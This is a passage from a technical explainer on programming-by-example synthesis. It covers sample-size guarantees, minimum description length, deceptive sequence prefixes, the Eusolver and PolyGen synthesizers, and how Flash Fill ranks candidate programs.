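For the whole language this is enormous or infinite, so SynGuar applies the formula to the version space that remains after a few examples, and then requests fresh ones. This keeps to the rule of fixing the weights in advance, because the version space is settled before the fresh examples arrive and the formula counts only those.

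In one task, the program must take the first four words of a string and put commas between them. The error limit is 5 percent and d is 0.02.

| Examples seen | Consistent programs | Further examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | 2,018 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 7 | 216 | 186 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 |

SynGuar stops the first phase after 12 examples and then requires 137 more, making 149 in total. Without these additional examples, the synthesizer overfits. After two examples, it returned a program that takes the first two characters as the first word, because both inputs happened to have a separator as their third character. It was still overfitting after nine examples.

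The stopping rule is designed to continue the first phase only while more examples are expected to reduce the total needed. After each batch, SynGuar adds (ln|H| − ln(1/d)) / e to the number of examples seen so far, or adds nothing if that quantity is negative. It keeps the smallest total so far and ends the first phase once the number of examples seen exceeds that total. Wang and colleagues prove that, with small enough batches, the rule never takes more than twice as many examples as the best rule of the same type would take on the same sequence.

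The procedure requires a count of the consistent programs. An overcount is safe, since it only leads SynGuar to ask for more examples than necessary. Wang and colleagues built two versions:

- SynGuar-PROSE uses the compact version space that PROSE already stores. It adds the counts where the version space offers alternatives and multiplies them where a program combines independent parts.
- SynGuar-STUN builds small programs, groups them by which examples they get right, and joins them with conditionals. It keeps a count for each group. It searches programs with no conditionals first, then one, then two, and gives each of these three sets a third of the allowed risk.

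They tested both with an error limit of 5 percent and d = 0.02, and compared them with the same synthesizers given four random examples. A run counted as correct only if its program was equivalent to the target, which is stricter than keeping the error within 5 percent.

| Version | Tasks | Average examples | Correct runs | Correct runs with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynGuar-PROSE | 16 | 197 | 481 of 512 | 176 of 512 |
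| SynGuar-STUN | 59 | 357 | 159 of 177 | 121 of 177 |

The comparison shows that four random examples are too few, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether computing the number is better than asking for 200 examples every time. The number needed varies between tasks, from about 140 to 1,400 for SynGuar-STUN, and depends on how many programs the synthesizer has to consider. When the target program had no conditionals, SynGuar-STUN needed between 141 and 419 examples to return a program that also had none. Returning a program with one conditional would have taken 1,166 more examples on average.

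The guarantee covers only inputs like those Wang and colleagues sampled, which for SynGuar-PROSE were random strings of 8 to 16 characters, such as "gsa-ub hn lpa". A program that is right on 95 percent of such strings could do much worse on a column of real names.

SynGuar also needs an oracle, a person or program that gives the correct output for any input. If the oracle is an existing program that someone wants to reconstruct, getting a few hundred outputs takes almost no effort. For a spreadsheet user, though, supplying 197 outputs would be about as much work as filling in the column by hand.

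## When a lookup table is shorter than the rule

A preference for short programs can favor memorizing when there are few examples. With two names in the column, "AL" and "AT" take up less space than any of the three rules for initials. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives a way to calculate how many examples it takes for a rule to become shorter.

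### Two-part description length

The simplest version of the principle, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls crude MDL, picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H).

Here H is a program, L(H) is its length in bits, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to write down whatever H leaves unexplained in the data D. For a consistent program, L(D | H) is essentially zero. With no program, L(H) is zero and L(D | H) is the length of the full list of outputs.

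Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the sum as the length of a message. Two people have the same table, but one copy lacks the output column. The person with the full copy can send either the column itself or a rule for computing it plus a list of exceptions.

Suppose R1, the rule that keeps the capital letters, is 60 bits long, and each stored character takes 8 bits. The table below adds Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, Ludwig van Beethoven and Claude Shannon in that order, and leaves out the few bits that mark where each row ends.

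| Examples | R1 | Outputs only | Name lengths and outputs | Full names and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16 | 24 | 112 |
| 2 | 60 | 32 | 48 | 216 |
| 3 | 60 | 48 | 72 | 392 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | 96 | 520 |

The bare list of outputs is shorter than R1 for up to three examples (48 bits) and longer from the fourth (64 bits). In general, if each output takes c bits and the rule takes L bits, the list is longer than the rule once there are more than L/c examples.

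If T stores the full names as keys, its first row takes 96 bits for the 12 characters of "Ada Lovelace" and 16 for the initials, which is already more than R1. But these four names all have different lengths, so a table can use the length as an 8-bit key instead, and that table is shorter than R1 for two examples.

In Quinlan and Rivest's message, the receiver already has the inputs, so the fair comparison is with the bare list. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the length of the inputs, and describes this as common practice when the goal is to predict outputs from inputs. However, the bare list only works if the names arrive in their original order. A memorizing program that looks up its answers needs keys of some kind, and their length depends on how compactly the language can distinguish the inputs.

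The point at which the rule becomes shorter also depends on how the outputs are encoded. If both people know that every output is a pair of capital letters, each output takes 9.4 bits instead of 16, and R1 becomes shorter than the lookup table only at the seventh example. Quinlan and Rivest warn that an inefficient code for exceptions tends to produce overly large trees. Here, the 16-bit code makes the rule look worthwhile three examples too early.

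A rule can be shorter than the list of examples and still be wrong. The Occam bound gives no guarantee for a 60-bit program until there are at least 45 examples.

### Paying for exceptions

Two-part description length also allows programs that get some examples wrong. In Quinlan and Rivest's scheme, identifying k exceptions among n examples takes up to

log₂(n + 1) + log₂(number of ways to choose k items from n)

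bits, and the correct outputs cost extra. Suppose the user wants middle initials in the column of a thousand names, three of which have a middle part. R2 gets those three wrong. Identifying them costs 37 bits and their three-letter outputs cost 72, which makes 109 bits on top of R2's own length. R1 costs 60 bits in total, so it is the better choice however short R2 is. If only one name had a middle part, the exception would cost 44 bits, and R2 would be the better choice if its own length were 16 bits or less.

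Quinlan and Rivest give an example in which a rule that fits all the data takes more bits to send than the answers it predicts. Their data describe 14 Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and record whether each one suited an unspecified activity. A decision tree, which is a program made of nested conditionals, classifies all 14 correctly. The tree takes 18.2 bits and stating that it has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. Sending the 14 yes-or-no answers directly takes 14 bits. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that no tree with any tests in it shortens the description of these data, and that the best guess for a new morning is the more common answer, yes.

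This caution can go too far. On two of six other data sets, MDL made noticeably more errors than C4, an established method (17.9 percent against 13.6, and 20.5 against 14.9), probably because MDL's trees were too small. Counting each bit of the data part twice lowered MDL's error rates on those two to 11.5 and 13.5 percent, though there was little theory to justify the double weight. In the initials example, the same change would make R1 the better choice from the second example instead of the fourth.

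### When a recurrence beats storage

In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) applied two-part description length to integer sequences. His program reads a sequence one term at a time and compares the description length of the terms so far, stored as a list, with that of the shortest recurrence that reproduces them. A recurrence computes each term from earlier ones, and the number of earlier terms it uses is its order, r. In the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each term after the second is the sum of the two before it, so r is 2. The coefficients of a recurrence can be constants or polynomials in the position n, of degree at most d.

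The program uses the Elias gamma code, in which a whole number k costs 2⌊log₂(k + 1)⌋ + 1 bits, plus one bit if it needs a sign. The description of the Fibonacci recurrence has four parts:

- the order, 2, which costs 3 bits
- the degree, 0, which costs 1 bit
- the coefficients 1, 1 and −1, which cost 4 bits each
- the first two terms, 0 and 1, which cost 2 and 4 bits

The total is 22 bits. Storing the first four Fibonacci numbers costs 19 bits and storing the first five costs 25, so on length alone the recurrence is better from the fifth term. But the program only adopts it at the seventh, because it has to work out the coefficients first. Every three consecutive terms give one equation for the three unknown coefficients, and the program requires two more equations than unknowns as a guard against coincidence. It therefore needs five equations, which take seven terms. The general formula,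 with s = 2 spare equations, is

n = (r + 1)(d + 1) + s + r.

Ganeshan tested this on 61 well-known sequences, 46 of which have a recurrence of this kind. For 41 of these, the formula gave the exact point at which the recurrence first became shorter than storing the terms, and it was within one term for the other five. A prediction from the lengths alone was never exact and was off by 3.2 terms on average. Part of the formula's success is built in, because the program doesn't accept a recurrence of a given order and degree until it has the number of terms the formula predicts. The experiment also showed that storage was always the longer option by then.

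Making the terms larger does not change how many the program needs to find the recurrence. Ganeshan changed the second Fibonacci term from 1 to increasingly large numbers, up to 10^12. Storing 34 terms went from taking 759 bits to 3,377, and storing the recurrence went from 22 to 98, but the program still found the recurrence at the seventh term. The description of a recurrence includes its first terms, so larger terms lengthen both the recurrence and the list by about the same factor.

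This result doesn't apply to the initials. R1 contains no outputs, so longer outputs lengthen only the list. If each output were ten characters (80 bits), R1 would be shorter than the list even with just one example.

### Deceptive prefixes

A sequence has a deceptive prefix if its first terms fit a cheaper rule than the one that governs the whole sequence. Ganeshan constructed sequences like this, including one that repeats 0101010 forever. Its first seven terms alternate between 0 and 1, but the eighth is another 0. His code gives these costs in bits:

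| Terms seen | Storage | Cheapest recurrence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | none |
| 7 | 27 | 20 (alternate between 0 and 1) |
| 8 | 29 | none |
| 17 | 57 | 48 (repeat every seven terms) |

The program adopts the wrong recurrence at the seventh term and drops it at the eighth. It then stores every term until the seventeenth, when it finds the right recurrence. Misleading prefixes also arise by chance. Ganeshan generated 440 random repeating sequences of 0s and 1s, and the program changed its choice of recurrence in 21.8 percent of them. The rate was zero for periods of four or less and 45 percent for period 12.

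Much longer deceptive prefixes exist. Ekhad, Sloane and Zeilberger (2016), in *Automated Proofs (or Disproofs) of Linear Recurrences Satisfied by Pisot Sequences*, studied sequences in which each term is the square of the previous term divided by the term before that, rounded to the nearest whole number. If the first two terms are 30 and 989, the sequence obeys

aₙ = 33aₙ₋₁ − 2aₙ₋₂ + 30aₙ₋₃ − 11aₙ₋₄

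up to n = 15,888 and breaks it at n = 15,889. The recurrence has a discrepancy that starts at about 0.275 and grows by roughly 0.004 percent per term, and rounding hides it until it passes 0.5. In Ganeshan's code this recurrence costs 146 bits, while storing the terms it gets right would cost more than a billion. Even an enormous saving, then, doesn't prove that a rule is right. The Occam bound doesn't apply either, because the first terms of a sequence aren't a random sample of all its terms.

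A proof can settle whether a recurrence holds for every term. Another of these sequences, which starts with 4 and 7, was known to obey a simple recurrence for 50,000 terms, and Ekhad and colleagues proved that it always does.

### Twenty thousand sequences

Ganeshan also ran his program on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), using 30 terms of each. It found a recurrence that fit all 30 terms for 2,780 sequences. For another 1,887, the recurrences it found fit only a shorter prefix. A longer recurrence might still have existed for these, so he ran the program again on every term the OEIS had.

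| Result for the 1,887 sequences | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence found with more terms | 29 | 1.54% |
| No recurrence, at least 40 terms available | 1,698 | 89.98% |
| No recurrence, fewer than 40 terms available | 160 | 8.48% |

According to the paper's abstract, 89.98 percent of all sequences that fit a recurrence on some prefix fit none at full length. That wording is too broad, because the percentage excludes the 2,780 sequences whose recurrence fit all 30 terms. With those included, 4,667 sequences fit a recurrence at some point, and the 1,698 that fit none at full length are about 36 percent of that total.

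For 1,887 of the 4,667 sequences (about 40 percent), no recurrence held through the thirtieth term. That is a high failure rate for a method that accepts a recurrence only when it is shorter than the stored terms and has two spare equations to support it.

Rules that fit more terms seem to hold up better. In *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) built a system that searches for programs to generate entire OEIS entries, in a language with loops and conditionals. It keeps the smallest and the fastest program for each sequence. They tested these programs on 100 further terms, where the OEIS had them. Of the programs that finished in time, 90.57 percent of the smallest matched all the new terms, compared with 77.51 percent of the fastest. More of the smallest programs ran out of time (14,701 against 11,056), and those may have been for harder sequences, so the comparison isn't perfectly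 even. A common mistake was to approximate a number such as π, which works for early terms and fails later.

### Shortening a program after the search

A synthesizer can shorten a program after finding it. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) started with programs from PushGP, a system that evolves programs through random changes and selection. The programs solved 24 exercises typical of introductory programming courses, and all passed every training example.

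The shortening procedure deletes one or a few random pieces of a program and runs it on the training examples. If the errors are unchanged, it keeps the shorter version. Otherwise, it restores the pieces. Helmuth and colleagues tried five variants of this procedure, running each variant 100 times on every program, with 10,000 steps per run. They then tested the shortened programs on unseen inputs and counted a program as general only if it got all of them right.

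| | General after shortening | Not general after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| General before | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Not general before | 53,787 | 102,617 |

The share of general programs rose from 65 to 76 percent. Shortening the programs repaired about a third of those that had failed on unseen inputs and broke just over 1 percent of those that had passed.

Deleting code that makes no difference to the examples can improve a program, because that code can still affect other inputs. For example, the version of R1 with an added exception prints "ZZ" for "Grace Brewster Hopper". If her name isn't among the examples, deleting the exception corrects her output and leaves every example output unchanged. The same process can also remove code that the user needs but the examples never use. In an exercise called Double Letters, shortening one of the six original programs often produced a version that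 failed on unseen inputs.

However, deletion can't turn a lookup table into a rule. Each row of T is needed for one of the examples, so the procedure would restore any row it deleted. Shortening removes special cases that no example uses, but it keeps the ones that memorize examples.

Most of the repaired programs had fewer than about 25 instructions, constants and code blocks. Helmuth and colleagues describe this as a correlation, if not causation. The exercises whose programs generalized least also had some of the longest programs after shortening, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. The variant that produced the smallest programs ranked last of the five for generalization, though the differences between variants weren't statistically significant. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence because it follows the same programs.

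*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) found a similar correlation in language models. The models had to write a logical formula that picked out the labeled objects in several small artificial worlds. Compact formulas generalized far better than bloated ones to worlds the models had not seen.

### Targets with no short rule

Sometimes no rule is shorter than the table, and Grünwald's counting argument shows how common this is. There are 2^n sequences of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so a code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the sequences by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

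Suppose a company gives each of 100 customers a random two-letter code. Storing the codes takes 940 bits, and the chance that some program in the language shorter than 920 bits can reproduce them is below one in a million, so the lookup table is the right program. It can't supply a new customer's code, but no rule could predict that code either. International dialing codes are a similar case.

Many targets are partly regular. Most English nouns form their plural by adding "s", but "child" and "mouse" don't. The best description of such a target is a short rule with a list of exceptions.

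Failing to find a shorter rule doesn't show that none exists. With three names in the column, the bare list is shorter than R1 even if R1 is what the user wants. Whether a rule is shorter than the list also depends on the language. No recurrence of Ganeshan's kind generates the primes, so his program stores them term by term. Gauthier and colleagues' system, which searches a richer language, found more than 20 different programs for the primes or for sequences that closely resemble them.

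## Searching without a separate branch for each example

A synthesizer that tries programs in order of size finds the shortest one consistent with the examples, but the time it needs grows exponentially with that program's size. Conditionals soon make programs too long to find this way. "If x ≤ y then y else x", which returns the larger of two numbers, counts as only six symbols, but a search by size builds hundreds of expressions before reaching it. Its parts are much smaller, with one symbol each for x and y and three for x ≤ y.

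*Synthesis through Unification* (Alur, Černý and Radhakrishna, 2015) proposed searching for a program's expressions and conditions separately. In its version for examples, a term solver looks for expressions, called terms, that are each right on some of the examples and together cover all of them. A unifier then looks for conditions that send each input to a term that is right for it. This divide-and-conquer search can find much longer programs, but it also makes memorizing easy, because an example's own output, written as a constant, is always right on that example, and the unifier can always add another branch. Banning conditionals would prevent this, but these tasks need them.

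### Eusolver

The best-known synthesizer of this type is Eusolver, which Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa (2017) describe in *Scaling Enumerative Program Synthesis via Divide and Conquer*. Given a set of examples, it works in three stages:

1. It generates terms from the smallest up and notes which examples each one gets right. It drops a term if an earlier one is right on exactly the same examples, and stops once every example has a term.
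2. It generates conditions from the smallest up, dropping any that gives the same answers on the examples as an earlier one.
3. It builds a decision tree. If one term is right on a whole group of examples, that group becomes a leaf. Otherwise, Eusolver splits the group with a condition and repeats the process on each half. If the conditions so far can't produce a tree, it generates another term and another condition and tries again.

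To choose a condition, Eusolver measures how mixed a group is by its entropy,

H = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t),

where P(t) is the probability that a random example from the group belongs to term t. If several terms are right on an example, they share its probability in proportion to how many examples in the group each gets right. The best condition is the one that leaves the least entropy, averaged over the two halves and weighted by their sizes. (The paper labels this average the information gain and says to maximize it. That is a slip, since it would select the worst condition.)

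### One constant per example

Suppose a user wants the larger of two numbers, and the language has the terms 0, 1, x, y and their sums. The user supplies two examples: (1, 0) gives 1, and (−1, 0) gives 0. The term 0 is right on the second example and 1 is right on the first, so together they cover both. Eusolver drops x because it is right on the same example as 1, and drops y because it matches 0. The condition x ≤ y separates the two examples, so Eusolver can return

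if x ≤ y then 0 else 1.

The condition is the one the user needs, but the program has memorized both outputs.

Eusolver, by Alur and colleagues, keeps the terms it drops so that it can use them if a verifier finds a counterexample. When the verifier finds that the program is wrong on (1, 2), Eusolver replaces 0 with y, which it had dropped, because y is correct on this input too. After a later counterexample, it replaces 1 with x. Without a verifier, this repair depends on the user happening to supply a useful third example.

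Suppose the user does add (1, 2) with the output 2. Then y is right on two examples, and the terms 0, 1 and y cover all three. The condition x ≤ y puts the second and third examples in one group. On the second, y gets two thirds of the probability and 0 gets one third, while on the third y gets all of it. Averaged over the group, y has probability 5/6 and 0 has 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The other group has one example and one term, so its entropy is zero, and the weighted average for the two groups is 0.43 bits. The average for the condition 0 ≤ x is 1.00, so Eusolver chooses x ≤ y and returns "if x ≤ y then y else 1".

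More constants in the language make the problem worse. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Synthesis through Unification*, the published version of their work on Occam solvers, give a task with three inputs and nine examples:

| Term | Examples it gets right |
|---|---|
| x + 1 | (0, 1, 2) → 1, (1, 0, 2) → 2, (−1, 3, 2) → 0 |
| y + 1 | (0, 2, 0) → 3, (−1, 3, 0) → 4, (−1, 1, −1) → 2 |
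| z + 1 | (0, 0, 1) → 2, (−3, 3, −2) → −1, (−1, 0, 4) → 5 |

Three terms are enough, but if the language includes the constants from −1 to 5, Eusolver collects those seven instead because they are smaller terms. Information gain can also favor unhelpful conditions. Splitting on x ≥ 0 makes the mix of terms more uneven, which counts as a gain, but all three terms remain on both sides. The tree then has to separate them twice, which roughly doubles its size.

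### Why Eusolver is not an Occam solver

An Occam solver's output may grow with the number of examples, but only sublinearly. Ji and colleagues use a family of tasks, one for each number n, to prove that Eusolver breaks this limit. The inputs are 1 to n, the target is x + 1, and the user supplies an example for every input. The available terms are the constants 2 to n + 1, followed by x + 1. Each constant is correct on exactly one example, so the term solver collects all n constants and stops before it reaches x + 1.

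Each term takes log₂(n + 3) bits, rounded up. For n = 1,000, the target takes 10 bits and Eusolver's program takes at least 10,000. As n increases, the target's length grows logarithmically, while the program's length grows faster than n. The program's length therefore eventually exceeds any fixed power of the target's length multiplied by n raised to a fixed exponent below 1.

The proof assumes that Eusolver stops generating terms once it has covered the examples, but the algorithm published by Alur and colleagues generates one more term before each attempt at a tree. In this family that term is x + 1, and Eusolver would return it. A small change to the family restores the result: n extra terms, each correct on a different pair of examples, come before x + 1, and the conditions begin with x ≤ 1, x ≤ 2 and so on. Eusolver then completes a tree before it reaches x + 1. The tree has at least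 n/2 leaves because none of its terms is correct on more than two examples.

### How PolyGen limits terms and conditions

Eusolver keeps each part of the program small but doesn't limit the number of parts. Ji and colleagues built PolyGen to limit both.

PolyGen's term solver limits the number of terms to k, limits the size of each term, and raises both limits gradually. If k terms can cover all the examples, at least one of them is right on at least 1/k of the examples. PolyGen therefore draws a few examples at random, which may all belong to the same term, and finds the smallest linear expression that fits them. It keeps the expression only if it is within the size limit and right on at least 1/k of all the examples. In the task above, with k = 3, two random draws both come from the x + 1 row with probability 1/9, and PolyGen makes 18 such pairs of draws. Once it has x + 1, it removes the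 examples that this term covers, lowers k by one and continues with the rest.

The 1/k requirement stops the search from using a separate constant for each example. A constant that is right on only one of nine examples isn't allowed until k reaches nine. The constant 2 is right on three of the nine, so PolyGen may try it. Two terms would then have to cover the other six examples. If the search finds no such pair within the size limit, it goes back and tries another term. The limit on k can grow with the logarithm of the number of examples, but not in proportion to the number.

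The unifier arranges the terms in a decision list, which tests one condition after another. For the nine examples, this list is equivalent to the intended program:

- if x + y ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1, return x + 1
- otherwise, if x + y ≥ 1 or y + z ≤ 0, return y + 1
- otherwise, return z + 1

A list with m terms needs only m − 1 conditions, but each condition may be long. PolyGen writes each condition as several clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a set of comparisons joined by "and". To build a clause, it collects every comparison that holds on all the examples the clause must accept. It then repeatedly picks the comparison that excludes the most unwanted examples for its size. With N examples, the resulting clause is less than 2(ln N + 1) times as long as the shortest possible one. To limit the number of clauses, PolyGen uses the 1/k requirement again. If k clauses are enough, one of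 them must hold on at least 1/k of the examples the condition must accept.

Combining these limits gives the guarantee for the whole program. Suppose the total length of the terms grows no faster than N^b, and the unifier's output is at most that length raised to the power a, times N^c. The length of the whole program then grows no faster than N^(ab + c), and PolyGen is an Occam solver if ab + c is below 1. For its unifier, a is 8, and b and c can be arbitrarily close to zero.

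This guarantee is very weak in practice. The bound on the program's length grows slightly faster than the 16th power of the target's length, and for a target of 60 bits, 60^16 is about 3 × 10^28. Ji and colleagues call the bound loose because it allows for conditions that programmers seldom write. The theorem does rule out a program that grows in proportion to the examples.

### PolyGen against Eusolver and Euphony

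The comparison used 100 tasks in integer arithmetic with conditionals, 82 of them from the SyGuS competition. The other 18 required synthesizing the step that combines two partial results in a divide-and-conquer algorithm. The third synthesizer, Euphony, uses statistical models of programs to speed up Eusolver, as *SyGuS-Comp 2017* (2017) explains. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds. In one setting a verifier supplied counterexamples, and in the other the examples were random, with inputs between −50 and 50. The figures for examples and time are averages relative to PolyGen, over the tasks both synthesizers solved.

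| | PolyGen | Eusolver | Euphony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples: tasks solved | 97 | 65 | 51 |
| Examples needed | 1 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| Time | 1 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Random examples: tasks solved | 93 | 65 | 53 |
| Examples needed | 1 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| Time | 1 | 12.8 | 15.1 |

PolyGen's advantage in the number of random examples needed looks small partly because the table leaves out tasks that only PolyGen solved. Ji and colleagues reran the other two solvers on those tasks with 30 minutes per attempt and recorded how many examples still produced a wrong program, which gives a lower bound on the number needed. With these bounds included, both solvers needed at least 3.3 times as many examples as PolyGen. On one task, finding the largest sum of any consecutive stretch of a list, Eusolver needed 393 examples and PolyGen needed 10.

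These counts are lower than a user would need in practice. In the random setting, a hidden checker stopped each run at the first correct program. A user with only examples can't tell when a program is correct. Random examples also rarely expose some mistakes. For example, "if x < 0 then 1 else 0" differs from the same program with x ≤ 0 only when x is 0, which happens in about one random input in a hundred.

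Ji and colleagues also put Eusolver's components into PolyGen one at a time. With Eusolver's unifier, PolyGen needed 1.64 times as many counterexamples, or 1.29 times as many random examples. With Eusolver's term solver, the figures were 1.15 and 0.96. Although the proof is about a flaw in how Eusolver chooses terms, its choice of conditions accounts for most of the extra examples on these tasks. An example gives less information about a condition, which is only true or false, than about a term, whose value is a whole number. PolyGen's term solver mainly saves time.

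Returning the shortest program works at least as well when it is feasible. An improved version of Esolver, which always returns the shortest program, needed 29 percent fewer random examples than PolyGen on the tasks both solved, but it solved only 15 tasks and took 43 times as long. When given counterexamples instead, it solved 26 tasks, and PolyGen's program was just as short on 20 of them. Alur and colleagues found that Eusolver also matched the shortest solution on 108 of 112 competition tasks, so the outcome described in the proof is possible but unusual.

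### Dividing a task into steps

Recent work divides programs into successive steps instead of branches. In DeepCoder's list language, for example, a program can turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. One neural network, the decomposer, predicts the output of the next step, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. Another network, the synthesizer, writes one line of code to produce it. Each line runs on all the examples, so the steps don't give each example its own branch.

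Earlier systems trained the decomposer to imitate the intermediate results of reference programs. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prediction can be close to the reference and still be useless. For example, the predicted list [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the reference in three of five positions, but no single operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

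Their method keeps the imitation and adds a reward. The decomposer samples an intermediate result and passes it as a goal to the synthesizer, whose weights stay fixed. The reward increases with the probability that the synthesizer then assigns to the correct line of code. Training makes the sampled result more likely if its reward is higher than that of the decomposer's current first choice, and less likely if its reward is lower.

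| Tasks solved (percent) | Imitation only | With the synthesizer's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| DeepCoder, longer programs than in training | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| LambdaBeam | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| LambdaBeam, longer programs than in training | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| RobustFill | 94.1 | 94.1 |

LambdaBeam extends DeepCoder's language with a conditional and more flexible functions. Zenkner and colleagues had predicted no gain on RobustFill because its string programs build the output from left to right, which fixes the order of the steps. On DeepCoder, the decomposer trained with feedback matched the reference result in 32 percent of steps, while the one trained by imitation matched it in 79 percent. But the synthesizer wrote the correct line in 87 percent of steps, up from 73 percent. The method also helped Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model. In a single run, the model solved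 69 of 200 tasks with the method and 61 with the same amount of extra imitation training.

A task counted as solved only if the program was also right on one example held back from the synthesizer. This check catches some overfitting, but the percentages don't separate tasks where the program overfit from tasks where the search found nothing. The method also has no guarantee like PolyGen's, since it makes programs easier to find without limiting their length.

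### When a task needs many branches

Some tasks need many branches. In array_search_15, one of the competition tasks, the program must find where a number belongs among 15 sorted numbers. There are 16 possible answers, so the intended program has 16 branches that each return a different constant. PolyGen ran out of time on this task because the time its term search takes rises steeply with the number of terms.

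As examples are added, this program still has 16 branches, and each of its 16 constants is correct for more examples. A memorizing program looks similar, but it has one constant per example and gains a branch whenever a new output appears. Running the synthesizer again with twice as many examples can therefore help distinguish them.

The comparison fails for a table such as the international dialing codes, because the correct program also gains a branch with each new country until the examples include them all. An Occam solver can still return such a table if nothing shorter fits, since its size limit depends on the length of the target program, which here is itself a long list.

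## Ranking the programs that fit

A synthesizer that limits branches and constants can still find millions of programs that fit the examples, and it has to return one of them. Flash Fill stores them all in a graph and looks for the best path through it.

### A graph that holds every program

For each example, Gulwani's algorithm makes a node for every position in the output and draws an edge from each position to every later one. Each edge represents a substring of the output and is labeled with all the expressions that produce that substring from the input. Any path from the first node to the last gives a program that fits the example by joining the substrings in order.

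Suppose the language has these expressions for turning "Ada Lovelace" into "AL":

| Edge | Output | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A | constant "A"; first character; twelfth character from the end; first capital; letter before the first lowercase letter |
| 1 to 2 | L | constant "L"; fifth character; eighth character from the end; second capital; letter after the last space |
| 0 to 2 | AL | constant "AL" |

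The graph's 11 expressions represent 26 programs. The count of programs starts at 1 for node 0. The count for each later node is a sum over its incoming edges, where each edge contributes the count at its starting node times the number of expressions on it. Node 1 therefore has a count of 5, and node 2 has a count of 5 × 5 + 1 = 26. The saving is much larger for longer outputs. There are 512 ways to cut a ten-character output into pieces, but the graph has only 55 edges.

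The second example, "Alan Turing" with "AT", has its own graph, and Flash Fill intersects the two graphs by keeping the expressions that are right on both examples. Four of the five expressions for the first letter remain. The fifth, which takes the twelfth character from the end, fails because "Alan Turing" has only 11 characters. For the second letter, only "second capital" and "letter after the last space" work on both. Flash Fill also discards the constant "AL". The six remaining expressions combine into eight programs, including R2. Researchers call this technique version-space algebra because it can intersect and count sets of programs without listing their members.

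R1 and R3 are loops. Flash Fill finds R1 by comparing neighboring pieces. "First capital" and "second capital" differ only in their number, so it tries a loop that takes each capital in turn and keeps the loop if it reproduces part of the output. It adds the loop to the edge from 0 to 2, alongside the constant.

Flash Fill's language has conditionals too, so a program in it could memorize examples in separate branches, as T does. But the algorithm starts with each example in its own group and merges two groups whenever some program without conditionals fits both. If one such program fits all the examples, merging continues until a single group is left, so Flash Fill adds branches only when no such program exists.

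### Finding the best path

If every expression has a cost and a program's cost is the sum over its pieces, the synthesizer can find the cheapest program without listing the others. It keeps only the cheapest expression on each edge and works through the nodes from left to right:

best(j) = minimum over i < j of [best(i) + cheapest(i, j)], with best(0) = 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "first character" has a penalty of 3, "letter after the last space" has 4, the constant "AL" has 9, and the other expressions for each letter have higher penalties. Then best(1) is 3 and best(2) is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 9, which is 7, so the synthesizer returns R2.

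This works because replacing one piece with a lower-scoring one lowers the total by the same amount whatever the other pieces are. It fails for a score that depends on how pieces relate to each other. For example, a penalty for copying the same letter twice can't be assigned to any one edge.

### Gulwani's preferences

The 2011 version of Flash Fill had no numerical costs. Gulwani invoked Occam's razor and wrote down a list of preferences, some of which he described as subjective:

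- A program with fewer pieces is simpler.
- Copying from the input is simpler than printing a constant.
- A position defined by its surroundings, such as "after the last space", is simpler than a fixed one, such as "fifth character".
- A broad class of characters is simpler than a narrow one.

After one example, the list ranks the programs for initials as follows.

| Program | Pieces | Rank |
|---|---|---|
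| R3 | 1 (loop) | above R1, because "letter" is a broader class than "capital letter" |
| R1 | 1 (loop) | below R3 |
| R2 | 2 | below R1 and R3, because it has more pieces |
| Print "AL" | 1 | unclear |

The constant program has fewer pieces than R2, but it prints a constant where R2 copies from the input. The list doesn't rank these two preferences, and it has no rule for comparing constants with loops. Numerical penalties would decide between the programs, but the result depends on the numbers. If the penalty for the constant "AL" were 6 instead of 9 in the calculation above, the synthesizer would return the constant program and fill the whole column with "AL".

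Preferring broad classes can also be a mistake. In Gulwani's task of abbreviating names such as "International Business Machines", preferring R3 to R1 would produce "ICoSE" on the third row if the user had typed the abbreviations for only the first two.

### Learning the weights from solved tasks

No fixed preference for or against constants works for every task. Singh and Gulwani gave two conflicting tasks in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (2015). One user wants "Mr. Roger" from "Roger", so the "r" in "Mr." must be a constant. Flash Fill finds more than ten million programs for this example, including some that produce the "r" by lowercasing the first letter of the name. Those programs turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon". Another user wants "M.Sipser" from "Mark Sipser", where the single letter "M" must come from the input.

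Singh and Gulwani therefore scored programs by a weighted sum of features and learned the weights from solved tasks. The features include the length of a piece, whether its neighbors are constants, whether the program changes its case, and how often its position rule occurs in practice. For "Mr. Roger", the constants on either side of the "r" suggest that it is a constant too. For "M.Sipser", the rule "first capital letter" scores well because it is common. They learned separate weights for positions, single pieces and whole programs to keep the graph search fast.

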